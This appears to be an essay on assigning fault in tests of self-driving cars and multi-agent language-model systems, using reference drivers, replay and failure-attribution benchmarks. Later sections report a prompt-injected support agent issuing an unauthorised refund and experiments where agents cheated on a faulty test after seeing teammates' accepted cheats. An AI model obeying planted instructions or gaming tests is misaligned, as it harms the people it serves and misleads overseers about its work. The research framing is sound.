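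The likely explanation is speed, since a faster car is harder to hit from behind. The system without human data completed its drives in 3.8 seconds on average, while those with human data took about 6.4 seconds and more often waited for other cars. A tester who counted every collision would have favored the more aggressive system.

The filter is a clear improvement there, but it also excuses bad driving. In the braking case, the replayed car hits the test car from behind. Under all three rules, the test car is not at fault, whether it braked for a child or for a plastic bag.

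Letting the follower react doesn't reveal the needless braking either, because the follower then stops in time and the only remaining effect is a loss of comfort. Under the formula used by Distelzweig and colleagues, 2.5 seconds of braking at 6 m/s² in a nine-second drive lowers the total score by about 2%, even if the braking was necessary because the object was a child.

Filters can also wrongly blame the test car. When a replayed car cuts in just ahead of it and they collide, the test car appears to have run into the vehicle in front, so the rule counts it as at fault. When Cornelisse and colleagues tested their systems on the 200 most difficult scenarios they could find, the at-fault rate rose from 0.7% to between 2.1% and 2.8%. They point out that in some of these cases the replayed car cut in so abruptly that avoiding it was almost physically impossible. They consider it an open question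 how to judge collision avoidance fairly without relying on simple fault rules.

### What reacting traffic hides

A reckless test car can avoid collisions if the other drivers always brake in time. Suppose the test car pulls out at 5 m/s, 15 m in front of a car doing 15 m/s. If the other car reacts instantly, it can avoid a collision by braking at 3.3 m/s². A human who takes one second to react has only 5 m left and would need to brake at 10 m/s², close to the limit for any car on a dry road.

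The reacting cars in AETHER respond within a quarter of a second. nuPlan gives marks for keeping a safe time to collision, but the measure doesn't cover vehicles directly behind the test car. A system that regularly forces others to brake could therefore finish without being penalized.

nuPlan's own results include a possible example. Its simplest driving system goes straight ahead at constant speed and pays no attention to other traffic. In scenarios that begin behind a long vehicle, it scored 0.17 with replayed traffic and 0.44 with reacting traffic. The system was the same in both tests, so the improvement came from the other vehicles. Across all scenarios its score rose only from 0.32 to 0.37, and the order of the four systems tested did not change.

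Karnchanachari and colleagues also warn that tests with reacting traffic may favour systems that resemble that traffic. Their best performer and the cars around it both used the Intelligent Driver Model. Distelzweig and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested driving systems in several kinds of traffic. The table gives scores out of 100 on 1,000 scenarios chosen for their difficult interactions.

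| Driving system | Replayed traffic | Intelligent Driver Model | Traffic trained by self-play | Cautious traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 20.7 | 24.1 | 29.2 | 8.4 |
| Trained to imitate human drivers | 38.3 | 28.1 | 33.8 | 10.0 |
| Trained by self-play | 37.1 | 45.1 | 59.5 | 40.1 |

The imitator and the self-play system perform about equally in replayed traffic, but the self-play system does much better when the other cars use the Intelligent Driver Model. Replay favors a system that drives much like the recorded human. The self-play system does best among cars trained the same way. Even after 100 billion training steps, it had about ten times as many at-fault collisions with Intelligent Driver Model traffic as with those cars.

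The rule-based system and the imitator got their lowest scores in cautious traffic, because slow, hesitant cars blocked the way and a test car that never reaches its goal scores zero. Cautious traffic can therefore hide a system's reckless driving and make the system look more timid than it is.

### Discarding drives and combining the remedies

A tester could instead discard every drive that ends in a not-at-fault collision. In AETHER's replay condition, that would remove 30% of the drives, mostly ones in which the test car went more slowly than the human driver. These would include any drives in which it slowed down for a good reason. Two systems would also lose different scenes, so their remaining results would no longer be comparable.

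It is safer to set a limit before the test, such as a maximum distance from the recorded position, and to score each drive only until the car crosses it. Collisions then have no effect on which drives count. However, the test then covers only driving that stays close to what the human did.

For most purposes, the best starting point is to use traffic that reacts and apply a fault rule to the collisions that still happen. The tester should then repeat the drives with followers who react after different delays, such as half a second, one second and two seconds. This would expose both the needless stop and the reckless pull-out, because each leads to a collision once the follower is slow enough. To tell a needless stop from a necessary one, the tester still has to check what the car was braking for.

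Training needs more variety than testing does. Cornelisse and colleagues also trained systems directly against replayed traffic, so the systems learned to cope with traffic that never responds. These systems had at-fault collisions in 0.2% to 0.3% of scenarios with replayed cars, but in 0.8% to 1.2% when copies of themselves drove the other cars.

### Scripted users, approvers and colleagues

Tests of language-model agents can have the same problem. The closest equivalent of log replay is a conversation in which all the customer's messages are scripted in advance. Suppose the script was based on an agent that offered two flights and then asked for the booking number. A more careful agent asks for the booking number first and gets the reply "the nine o'clock one, please". It may then fail the task only because it asked its questions in a different order.

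The remedies are similar too. *CUEing User Simulators* filters by fault, setting aside failures that came from the user or the test environment. A language model that plays the customer can answer whatever the agent asks, but Jain and Sandhu found that the score then depends on which model the tester picks. Driving scores likewise depend on the choice of reacting traffic.

A scripted approver can also change the score. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 invoices, 20 of which have a wrong account number. The table compares an agent that never checks the numbers with one that always does.

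| Approver | Wrong payments, agent never checks | Wrong payments, agent always checks |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 20 | 0 |
| Catches nine errors in ten | 2 | 0 |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 |

Each agent behaves the same way in every row, but the measured benefit of checking falls from 20 payments to 2 and then to none. The tester sees the difference between the agents most clearly with the approver that approves everything, even though that approver cannot react.

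A fixed actor is a fair part of a test if correct behaviour by the agent still leads to a good result. The approver meets this condition, because an agent that checks the account number prevents the loss whatever the approver does. In driving tests, actors that cannot react make scores less reliable because a test car that rightly stops for a child still gets hit by the replayed car.

A tester can check this before using a script by running the test with a reference agent that follows the correct procedure. If the reference agent also suffers the harm, the problem is in the script, and the tester should rewrite it or stop counting that harm against the agents it tests. Zhang and colleagues applied the same principle to traffic, keeping only conflicts that the surrounding cars could avoid by driving reasonably.

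Scripted colleagues are the most likely to fail such a check. Suppose the agent under test asks the copying agent to confirm an account number, and the script answers "confirmed" to every question. An agent that asks and then pays loses the same 10,000 euros as one that never asks. If company procedure allows payment once a colleague has confirmed the number, the agent acted correctly and the script caused the loss. If the procedure requires the agent to look at the supplier's record, the test is fair, because doing so would have prevented the loss.

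The same script can therefore be fair for one task and unfair for another. A Shapley division can treat a scripted colleague as part of the environment, but it then assigns the whole loss to the remaining agents, whether or not they followed the procedure. The tester still has to decide what the agent could reasonably rely on and write that into the task before the test begins.

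## How much carelessness an agent must allow for

Deciding what an agent may rely on includes deciding how much of other people's carelessness it must guard against. On one view, an agent should answer only for breaking rules itself, while on the other it should also answer for failing to allow for other people's mistakes that it could have foreseen. The basic rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety are close to the first view. Tort law fits the second view because it sometimes requires people to foresee misconduct.

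Like Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, argues that a car cannot guard against everything. In comments on draft UN rules for automated driving, it pointed out that other road users behave unpredictably and that no car can stop instantly. But the second view also excuses collisions that nobody could have avoided, so the dispute is about collisions that someone else started and the agent could have prevented with some extra care.

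Britain's law commissions considered where to draw this line when preparing proposals for automated vehicles. The Scottish Law Commission lists three possible standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who doesn't cause an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. The second comes closest to holding a driver responsible only for breaking rules, since a driver could meet it and still hit every pedestrian who stepped out carelessly.

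### Reference drivers in UN Regulation 157

A tester can apply the "competent and careful" standard with a reference driver, a model of a competent, attentive human. The tester reruns the scene with the reference driver in the test car's place and the other actors making the same mistakes. If the reference driver avoids the collision or has a milder one, the tester attributes the difference in harm to the test car. If the reference driver does no better, the tester attributes none of the harm to the test car. The reference driver's behaviour is a default action in Richens and colleagues' sense, and the tester doesn't have to decide how much of the fault was the other driver's.

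UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, includes two reference drivers. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, describe both and test them on cut-ins, where another car moves into the lane just ahead. The first model works as follows:

1. It ignores the other car's sideways movement until that car is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its own lane.
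2. It then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
3. It brakes only if the time to collision, meaning the gap divided by the closing speed, is below 2 seconds.
4. Its braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 m/s² and stays there.

Suppose a test car is travelling at 25 m/s and a car travelling at 15 m/s cuts in, so the gap closes at 10 m/s. The gap shrinks by 11.5 m before the model brakes, by about 5.5 m while its braking builds up, and by about 4 m after that. The model therefore avoids a collision if the gap is at least 21 m when the other car begins to leave its lane.

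The second model, the fuzzy safety model, predicts both cars' paths and grades the risk on a scale from 0 to 1, rather than using a single threshold for danger. It brakes at up to 4 m/s² for a developing risk and at up to 6 m/s² when a collision is imminent.

Olleja and colleagues tested both models on 38 near-crashes from a US study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. They removed the human driver's braking from each recording and let each model respond instead. With no response, 24 of the events would have ended in a crash.

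The first model braked in 34 events, later than the human in 27 of them, and crashed in three. Its median delay compared with the human was half a second. The fuzzy model never crashed, but it braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 events, with a median lead of 0.7 seconds. It once braked for a car that was still two lanes away.

The human drivers had a perfect record partly because the researchers chose near-crashes. That choice probably made little difference, since only 3 of the 685 events in the original pool were crashes. The researchers also left out events involving distraction, which favours the humans. But two-thirds of the drivers were under 35, and the researchers suspect the group was no more careful than average.

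A reference driver that reacts too slowly makes the test too lenient. In the cut-in example, a human who brakes half a second sooner than the first model needs a gap of only 16 m. If the other car cuts in 18 m ahead, the model crashes, so the tester excuses a collision that this human would have avoided. An overcautious model makes the test too strict, because it may avoid a collision only by having slowed for a slight wobble that a competent human would ignore.

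Neither model can be used to judge the braking case, because both respond only to vehicles ahead or in neighbouring lanes. A suitable reference driver would have to distinguish a plastic bag from a child and take account of the car behind.

### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo's reference driver is called NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict", and its reaction time and evasive manoeuvres come from research on human drivers. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company used NIEON before starting driverless rides in San Francisco and Phoenix. The tests covered situations in which another road user does something surprising and the taxi has to respond urgently.

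NIEON is a demanding benchmark because it models a driver who never looks away from the danger, and every real driver sometimes does. The simulation also tries braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, then counts only the best result, which no human driver can do.

In a 2022 study, Waymo's researchers put NIEON, a model of an attentive human driver, into reconstructions of fatal crashes. It replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's surprising action, and it reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. This result does not measure how well Waymo's current software drives. But it is good evidence against holding agents responsible only when they break rules, since an attentive driver could have prevented most of the serious harm in those crashes.

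Waymo required its software to match or beat NIEON across groups of similar scenarios, because it thought beating the model in every variation was impractical. Software can therefore pass while doing worse than an attentive human in some scenarios. Waymo limited this by keeping the groups small, so that good results with cars, for example, could not make up for bad results with cyclists. The scenarios are not weighted by how often they happen, so the results don't give a crash rate.

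### The UN rules of June 2026

*First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) describes two parallel sets of rules for automated driving that a UN forum adopted on 24 June 2026. UN Regulation 185 is for places where regulators approve vehicles before sale, such as the European Union and Japan, and is binding there once in force. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries such as the United States, Canada and China, which must each decide whether to put it into domestic law.

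Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the participating countries on 30 July, and they have six months to object. The regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them object.

Both sets of rules require an automated car to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft global regulation, quotes two requirements that bear on other people's mistakes: the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and when a collision is unavoidable, the system "shall aim to mitigate its severity". The duty to mitigate has no exception for collisions that someone else started.

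The duty not to cause a collision depends on what "cause" means. A car that stops for a child and gets hit from behind has broken the rule if "cause" means a but-for cause, but has complied if it means something closer to fault. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation read this duty as an absolute ban and asked US regulators to replace it with a test of unreasonable risk. It noted that a footnote in the draft describes how complex causation is.

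Proposals from the drafting process lean towards the narrower meaning. *ADS guidance and interpretation*, from the vehicle-regulation tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, summarises a proposal to remove "collision" from the examples of a failure to meet the requirements, because other road users cause some collisions and others are unavoidable. The engineering body SAE proposed that manufacturers analyse the root cause of any collision during testing (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). If the automated system played a causal role, they would have to show how they had dealt with the problem before the car could be approved. A collision would therefore trigger an investigation but would not automatically count as a failure.

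The global regulation sets no numerical performance limits, so it leaves open what a competent and careful driver would do in a given scene. Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would let manufacturers use a reference driver, a behaviour-based method, or a combination, as long as they explain their choice. This flexibility creates a conflict of interest. Under Regulation 157, for example, whether a collision counts as preventable can depend solely on which of its two models is used. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a UN working group has put assessments of the competent and careful driver on its agenda for 7–11 December 2026.

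Foresight is even harder to test than reactions, because a car has to show it before anything goes wrong. The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, welcomed a requirement for anticipatory behaviour in an earlier draft of EU rules, but objected that the tests didn't guarantee anyone would check for it (*Response to the draft implementing act on certain automated driving systems (ADS)*).

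### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its preliminary facts in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

The taxi had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned into a side street, where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth vehicle and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front. The taxi was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h). It braked but hit her near its front right headlight, and she reported minor injuries.

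In *A commitment to transparency and road safety*, Waymo says its software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV and slowed the taxi from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It also says that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo doesn't name the model in the post, but the description fits NIEON.

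Five days later, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into a different question: whether the taxi showed "appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time, with children nearby (*ODI Resume*, 2026). The investigation also covers whether the taxi kept to posted speed limits.

Waymo's comparison begins when the girl appears, so the human in it presumably arrives at the same speed as the taxi. To see how much this matters, suppose the attentive human takes one second to react and then brakes at 7.6 m/s², the figure in Regulation 157. If this driver approached at 17 mph and hit the girl at 14 mph, she must have appeared about 8.8 m away. If the taxi braked equally hard from the same speed and distance and hit her at 6 mph, it must have reacted in about 0.72 seconds. The table shows what happens if only the approach speed changes.

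| Approach speed | Attentive human | Taxi's software |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | Hits her at 25 mph | Hits her at 24 mph |
| 17 mph | Hits her at 14 mph | Hits her at 6 mph |
| 15 mph | Hits her at 8 mph | Stops 1.0 m short |
| 13 mph | Stops 0.8 m short | Stops 2.4 m short |

The software always does better than a human driving at the same speed, but a human who approached at 13 mph would have avoided the collision that the software had at 17 mph. The taxi's responsibility therefore depends on when the comparison starts. If it starts when the girl appears, the taxi did better than the reference driver and bears no responsibility. If it starts when the taxi turned into the street, and a careful driver would have slowed to 13 mph, the taxi bears full responsibility for the collision.

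The one-second reaction time is an assumption, and the calculation leaves out both the time braking force takes to build up and the girl's movement. She had nearly crossed the taxi's path when it hit her, so a slower taxi might have missed her by arriving later.

A driver had several reasons to slow down. NHTSA mentions other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles, and the taxi had just been outside the school. In the taxi's favour, it was already going well below the 25 mph limit that applied at the point of impact. But a 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 m) earlier, and the NTSB's preliminary account doesn't give the taxi's speed inside it.

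In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, University of San Francisco researcher Riggs points out that many people exceed the limit in school zones and that a faster car would have caused a much more severe collision. So the taxi may have been safer than a typical driver and quicker to react than an attentive one, but less cautious than a careful one. The NTSB had not given a probable cause by early September 2026.

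A tester should start the comparison when the first warning signs become visible, which here means no later than the turn into the street. Starting much earlier would bring in decisions such as whether to take a route past a school at all. Starting at the warning signs requires different data from reaction times, which are fairly easy to measure. Someone has to observe how fast careful people drive past a line of cars outside a school.

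### Whom people blame when a human and a machine both err

A tester without a reference driver could ask people to judge who was to blame, but their answers may depend on whether a party is a machine. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked participants about imaginary crashes in which a car under the shared control of a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. When only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine, but when both did, they blamed the machine less. The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* also assigned the larger share of the blame to the human, although one verdict is weak evidence of a general pattern.

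De Freitas, Zhou and colleagues found a bias in the other direction in *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability*. Participants considered two-vehicle crashes in which the other driver was at fault. They held the maker of an automated car more liable than a human driver in the same position, apparently because the automated car drew their attention and made them think about what it could have done differently.

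The two results are compatible because a human who shares control of a car has a different role from a stranger in another vehicle. Together they suggest that graders may be too lenient on an agent with a careless human supervisor and too harsh on one that meets a careless stranger. A tester can check for this by giving some graders a version of the same record that describes the agent as a person.

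### A reference clerk for the invoice case

Evaluating an AI agent that pays invoices requires a different kind of reference actor, such as a competent, attentive clerk. Modeling the clerk would require data on what such people do. A tester could give 100 experienced clerks the same invoices with planted errors and record what they check and what they miss.

Suppose 90 of the 100 clerks notice a wrong account number, but only 20 notice a forged letter announcing new bank details. On a 10,000-euro payment, the clerks would lose an average of 1,000 euros to the wrong number and 8,000 euros to the forgery. An agent that misses both would lose the full 10,000 euros each time, so it would be charged the difference, 9,000 euros for the wrong number and 2,000 euros for the forgery. With this method, the tester doesn't have to decide in the abstract which frauds are foreseeable.

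The clerks must have the same information and powers as the agent. If the agent can't telephone a supplier, the clerks shouldn't be able to either. They should also be fresh, for the same reason that the NIEON model assumes a driver whose eyes are on the road. Clerks who were tired from processing 200 invoices that day would set a lower standard.

As in Santa Monica, the tester has to choose where the comparison starts. If it starts when the payment request arrives, it covers only whether the agent checks the number. If it starts when the company first registers the supplier, it also covers whether the agent confirmed the bank details then, as a careful clerk might have, making later mistakes easier to catch. The earlier start is fair only if the agent under test was responsible for registration.

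The model also needs testing against real behaviour. Olleja and colleagues recommend validating reference drivers against both crashes and near-crashes. The equivalent for clerks is to include errors that people missed as well as errors they caught. Otherwise the model may detect frauds that no clerk would have noticed.

### Whether the standard should rise with ability

A human benchmark may be too low for an agent that can do more than a human. Some respondents to the law commissions thought all three proposed standards were too low. The UN rules set a minimum, so a country or a tester can still set a higher standard.

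The economic model of accidents gives a reason to raise the standard. The further precaution that cost 1.5 and saved only 1 becomes worthwhile if software can take it for 0.2. A clerk may not have time to compare every invoice with five years of payments, but an agent might do so in seconds. Cheaper precautions can also justify a stricter legal standard under the same principle.

If each agent were held to a standard based on its own abilities, a developer that improved its agent's sensors would make the agent responsible for more collisions, and a developer that left sensors out would have an excuse. The method that divided responsibility between two vehicles in snow had this problem, because it assigned a larger share to the vehicle with the more reliable brakes.

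Testers should hold every agent in a test to the same standard and raise it in later editions as good systems improve. In the Santa Monica calculation, a standard based on the software's 0.72-second reaction time would hold a slower system responsible for hitting the girl at 14 mph, even though an attentive human would also have hit her at that speed. Testers should still report the human comparison separately, because someone deciding whether to replace human drivers needs to know whether the software is safer than they are.

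## Finding the responsible agent in records of AI agents working together

A reference clerk shows what a careful worker would have done with an invoice, but the tester still has to find out what each agent did and what difference it made. A driving simulator records positions and speeds, so a program can check who changed lanes or braked. Language-model agents are harder to check because they leave pages of messages, tool calls and explanations. Their behaviour also varies between runs, so the same model, given the same messages, may check an account number in one run and skip the check in the next.

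Most research on these records comes from people who want to repair the agents, so they look for which agent made the task fail, and at which step, rather than who was at fault.

### Naming the agent and the step

Shaokun Zhang and colleagues set this task in 2025 with a benchmark called Who&When. It contains 184 logs of failed runs, 58 from a team of agents that people designed and 126 from teams that software assembled. For each log, experts agreed on the responsible agent and the decisive step.

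Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, define the decisive step in a failed run as the earliest step where correcting the action and letting the run continue from there makes the task succeed.

The table gives the percentage of logs for which each method identified the right agent or step without being given the correct answer to the task.

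| Method | Agent, hand-designed team | Step, hand-designed team | Agent, assembled teams | Step, assembled teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| Model reads the whole log at once (2025) | 48.3 | 5.2 | 59.5 | 15.9 |
| Model reads one step at a time (2025) | 34.3 | 6.9 | 28.3 | 17.8 |
| Liao and colleagues (October 2026) | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |

Over all 184 logs, the best of the original methods found the right step about 14% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The 2026 method found it about 45% of the time. It starts where the failure becomes visible and works back through the steps whose output later steps used. It also looks for agents that keep repeating an action that doesn't work. This leaves at most four candidates, and a language model judges, without rerunning the task, whether repairing each one would have made the task succeed.

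The logs in Who&When record what each agent wrote but not the input it had at the time, and no method of reading the logs can recover that missing information. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that a developer could not reliably identify the cause of the failure in at least 21% of the logs. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs and includes the agents' inputs. A model that could search these records named the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and the description of the system, the figures fell to about 54% and 17%.

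Inputs missing from a log matter even more for judging fault than for finding causes. In the invoice case, if the copying agent had written "number verified against supplier record", the agent that skipped the check would look less careless, but someone reading a log without that message wouldn't know it had this excuse.

Early mistakes are also hard to find. In one of the three systems that Chen and colleagues studied, the model found 52% of the decisive steps that occurred in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third. A bad plan may cause no visible trouble until much later, when another agent fails to carry it out.

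### A cause without a standard of care

A decisive step is a but-for cause, chosen by a rule when there are several. In the invoice case, all three actors' steps are but-for causes. Under Who&When's rule, the earliest one is decisive, so the copying agent gets all the responsibility and the agent under test gets none, even if its only job was to check account numbers.

Chen and colleagues instead attribute the failure to the point where a later agent missed the error, if that agent was explicitly assigned to catch it. With a scripted approver, this rule makes the agent under test responsible for the lost 10,000 euros, provided that checking was its job. With a real approver whose job also included checking, the approver would be responsible. Like the old legal doctrine of last clear chance, the rule places the whole loss on one party.

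Chen and colleagues' rule includes part of a standard of care, because it takes into account each agent's role but not how careful the agent had to be. Suppose an agent chooses between two sensible ways of searching for a fact, and its choice leads to an outdated page. If the other way would have made the run succeed, the choice may count as decisive even though nobody was careless.

Liao and colleagues' method includes principles for settling some of these disputes, such as whether to hold responsible the agent that wrote a bad plan or the one that followed it. These principles are judgments about responsibility, but they are easy to overlook because the method uses causal language.

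Some failures have no decisive step, because correcting any one mistake would leave another that was enough to ruin the task. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose in *DCFA* choosing the step whose correction reduces the failure most. This works if a partial improvement is possible, but it doesn't help when two agents each leak the same password, since correcting either leak alone would still leave the password exposed.

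### Rerunning from a chosen step

A log can make a step look wrong without showing whether the run would have ended well otherwise. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, tests this by running the agent again. The method treats the run as a structural causal model and works as follows:

1. Record what the agent saw before each step, what it did, what its tools returned, and a score for the outcome.
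2. Return to the moment before one step, keeping everything earlier as it was.
3. Have the same model choose that step again.
4. Let the run continue to the end, and repeat this many times.
5. Compare how often the outcome is bad with what happened originally.

Shah's example is a customer-service agent that receives a message containing planted instructions to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to pay, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Suppose it follows the planted instructions 40% of the time. Rerunning the agent from the payment step always ends in a refund because it has already decided to pay, while rerunning it from the decision step ends in a refund 40% of the time.

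Rerunning from the harmless order lookup also gives 40%, because the agent then has to make its decision again, so the size of the effect doesn't distinguish the lookup from the decision. Shah therefore chooses the latest step at which a rerun still changes the outcome by more than chance would explain, which in this example is the decision to pay.

In the invoice case, the same rule can select any of the three actors. Suppose the copying agent miscopies 2% of account numbers. The table shows the chance of a loss when a tester reruns the failed payment from each step.

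| Rerun from | Agent checks half the time; approver catches 90% of errors | Agent checks half the time; approver approves everything | Agent never checks; approver approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0.1% | 1% | 2% |
| Checking | 5% | 50% | 100% |
| Approving | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Actor selected | Approver | Agent under test | Copying agent |

The last column shows a serious problem for scoring. An agent that never checks is not held responsible, because it would do the same thing again if the step were redrawn. Redrawing compares an agent with its own usual behavior, so it can detect a lapse but not consistent carelessness.

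Shah's software has other operations that can fix this, which let a tester force a particular action or swap in a different model from that step onward. Forcing the agent to check the number, or replacing it with a reference agent that always checks, would prevent the loss and expose the omission. But the tester then has to decide what the agent should have done, and the rerun had seemed to make such a standard of care unnecessary.

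For failures that take more than one mistake, Shah estimates each step's Shapley value, which is its average contribution when added to different groups of other steps. Adding a step to a group means keeping the original step instead of resampling it, and the step's contribution is how much this raises the chance of failure.

In one test, Shah built an artificial model in which the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong. Each went wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. Redrawing both gives a 9% chance of a bad outcome and keeping both wrong gives 100%, so the steps share responsibility for a difference of 0.91. Their estimated shares were 0.44 and 0.45, with roughly zero for an irrelevant third step. Rerunning from the first step would give an effect of 0.91, and rerunning from the second would give 0.70, which together are much more than the total to be shared.

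So far, the only evidence that Shah's method finds the right step comes from artificial models with known answers. The demonstrations use simulated tools because a tester can't undo a real payment and try again. Shapley values also share the weakness in the table's last column, because if an agent never checks, resampling its step doesn't change the outcome.

### Whether a replay matches the original

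In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) propose that anyone who attributes an agent's behaviour to something in its history should be required to test the claim by replay, which means freezing the run, changing only that part of the history, and letting the agent continue. They would also accept an estimate from a method validated against such experiments.

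Data from a safety benchmark called ActBench illustrate the danger of skipping this step. In 84.9% of 9,199 runs where an attack succeeded, the harmful instructions had reached the agent in a response from an online service. The benchmark delivered its attacks this way in 84.6% of the tasks that could be classified, so the high share among successful attacks doesn't show that such responses are especially dangerous. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02. The data therefore don't show whether the route made any difference.

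*ChainSWE* (2026), which Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite as a precedent, shows how a real intervention can help attribute failures. Coding agents working through a series of bugs fixed 58.9% when each bug came with a correct copy of the rest of the code, but 36.5% when they inherited the code left by earlier repairs. A tester who saw only the lower figure might blame the agent at the current step for damage that was already there.

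A counterfactual rerun is useful only if it starts from the same state as the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, and restored each state five times. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring that too eliminated every difference.

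A tester should compare a restored run with the original, since copies that agree with each other can all be wrong. It is less certain how much this matters for attribution, because the experiment followed a fixed series of actions with no language model, and the final result never changed.

Exact replay may be impossible for models that run on a provider's servers, where the same input can produce different outputs even at the least random setting. One rerun with a change and one without would then show very little, so a tester can run each version many times, using the unaltered history as a control. If the agent pays the wrong account in 30% of the control reruns and in 5% of the reruns with a misleading message removed, the message raised the risk by 25 percentage points.

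So far, replay has only slightly improved accuracy in identifying the decisive step, from 30.3% to 33.3% in Chen and colleagues' tests, or about seven more logs out of 220. These figures may understate replay's benefit, because they measure agreement with experts' labels, and the experts could be wrong about what would have happened.

### When experts choose different steps

Experts often disagree about which steps in these logs caused a failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 289 logs to three specialists with between five and more than ten years of experience in AI. Each specialist marked every step they thought helped cause the failure and described what the agent should have done instead. Of the steps that at least one specialist marked, all three marked only 16.2%, exactly two marked 27.8%, and just one marked 56.1%.

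Some of the disagreement was about strategy. For example, a specialist who expects an agent to search the web first might see starting by writing code as a mistake, while another might consider it reasonable.

In and colleagues conclude that a failure often has several plausible causes, and that language models scored badly on Who&When because the benchmark accepts only one. The invoice case supports the first conclusion, because choosing among its three causes requires a convention. The second is harder to establish, because their own benchmark gives partial credit for ranking steps in roughly the order of the experts' votes, and those scores can't be compared with scores for naming one exact step.

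Marking any number of steps also leaves more room for disagreement than choosing one. Chen and colleagues' annotators chose a single agent and step for each log. Before discussion, their agreement scores were 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Raters may also agree more when the facts are clearer. For *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, two psychology experts rated people's responsibility and blame in short stories, using four levels from none to high. They gave the same rating 86.8% of the time. In one story, a general lets a platoon leader choose which of two abandoned buildings to shell, and only the platoon leader and the soldier who fires know that workers are inside one of them. Readers of the story can tell who knew what and who gave the orders, but both are often unclear in an agent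 log.

In and colleagues deliberately gave their specialists no guidance on what counted as correct. A tester who wants a fault score should instead write down each agent's duties before the run. If the procedure requires the agent under test to compare every account number with the supplier's record, graders have much less to disagree about. They may still differ over how to divide the loss, as the judges did in *Jackson v Murray*.

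### A bad example from a teammate

Even a complete record of an agent's actions can mislead if another agent changed its behavior. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this effect, with 20,111 agents from six commercial models. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade agents to bypass tests or write code for particular test inputs, and an agent that did either to pass the faulty test counted as cheating. An agent that could not complete the task was told to write "ABORT" and explain why.

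Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had marked as accepted. Among those who saw only honest work, 4% did. In a more controlled experiment, Vaid planted different numbers of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | No cheats in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
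|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

GPT-4.1 cheated slightly less than Terra when the record contained no cheats, though the difference could be due to chance. It cheated far more than Terra when the record contained one. A tester who ran each model alone could therefore misjudge which would cheat more in a team.

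Seeing one accepted cheat was a cause of much of this cheating. For GPT-4.1, the rate rose from 9% to 86%, so at least (86 − 9) / 86, or about 90%, of the agents that cheated after seeing the example would not have cheated otherwise. For Luna, the same calculation gives 54%. The records can't show which agents those were.

On these facts, an agent that copied an accepted cheat was fully in breach of the rule, and the example did not lessen its fault. The rule was in every agent's instructions, and following it required only an honest report. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so another model in the same position could follow the rule.

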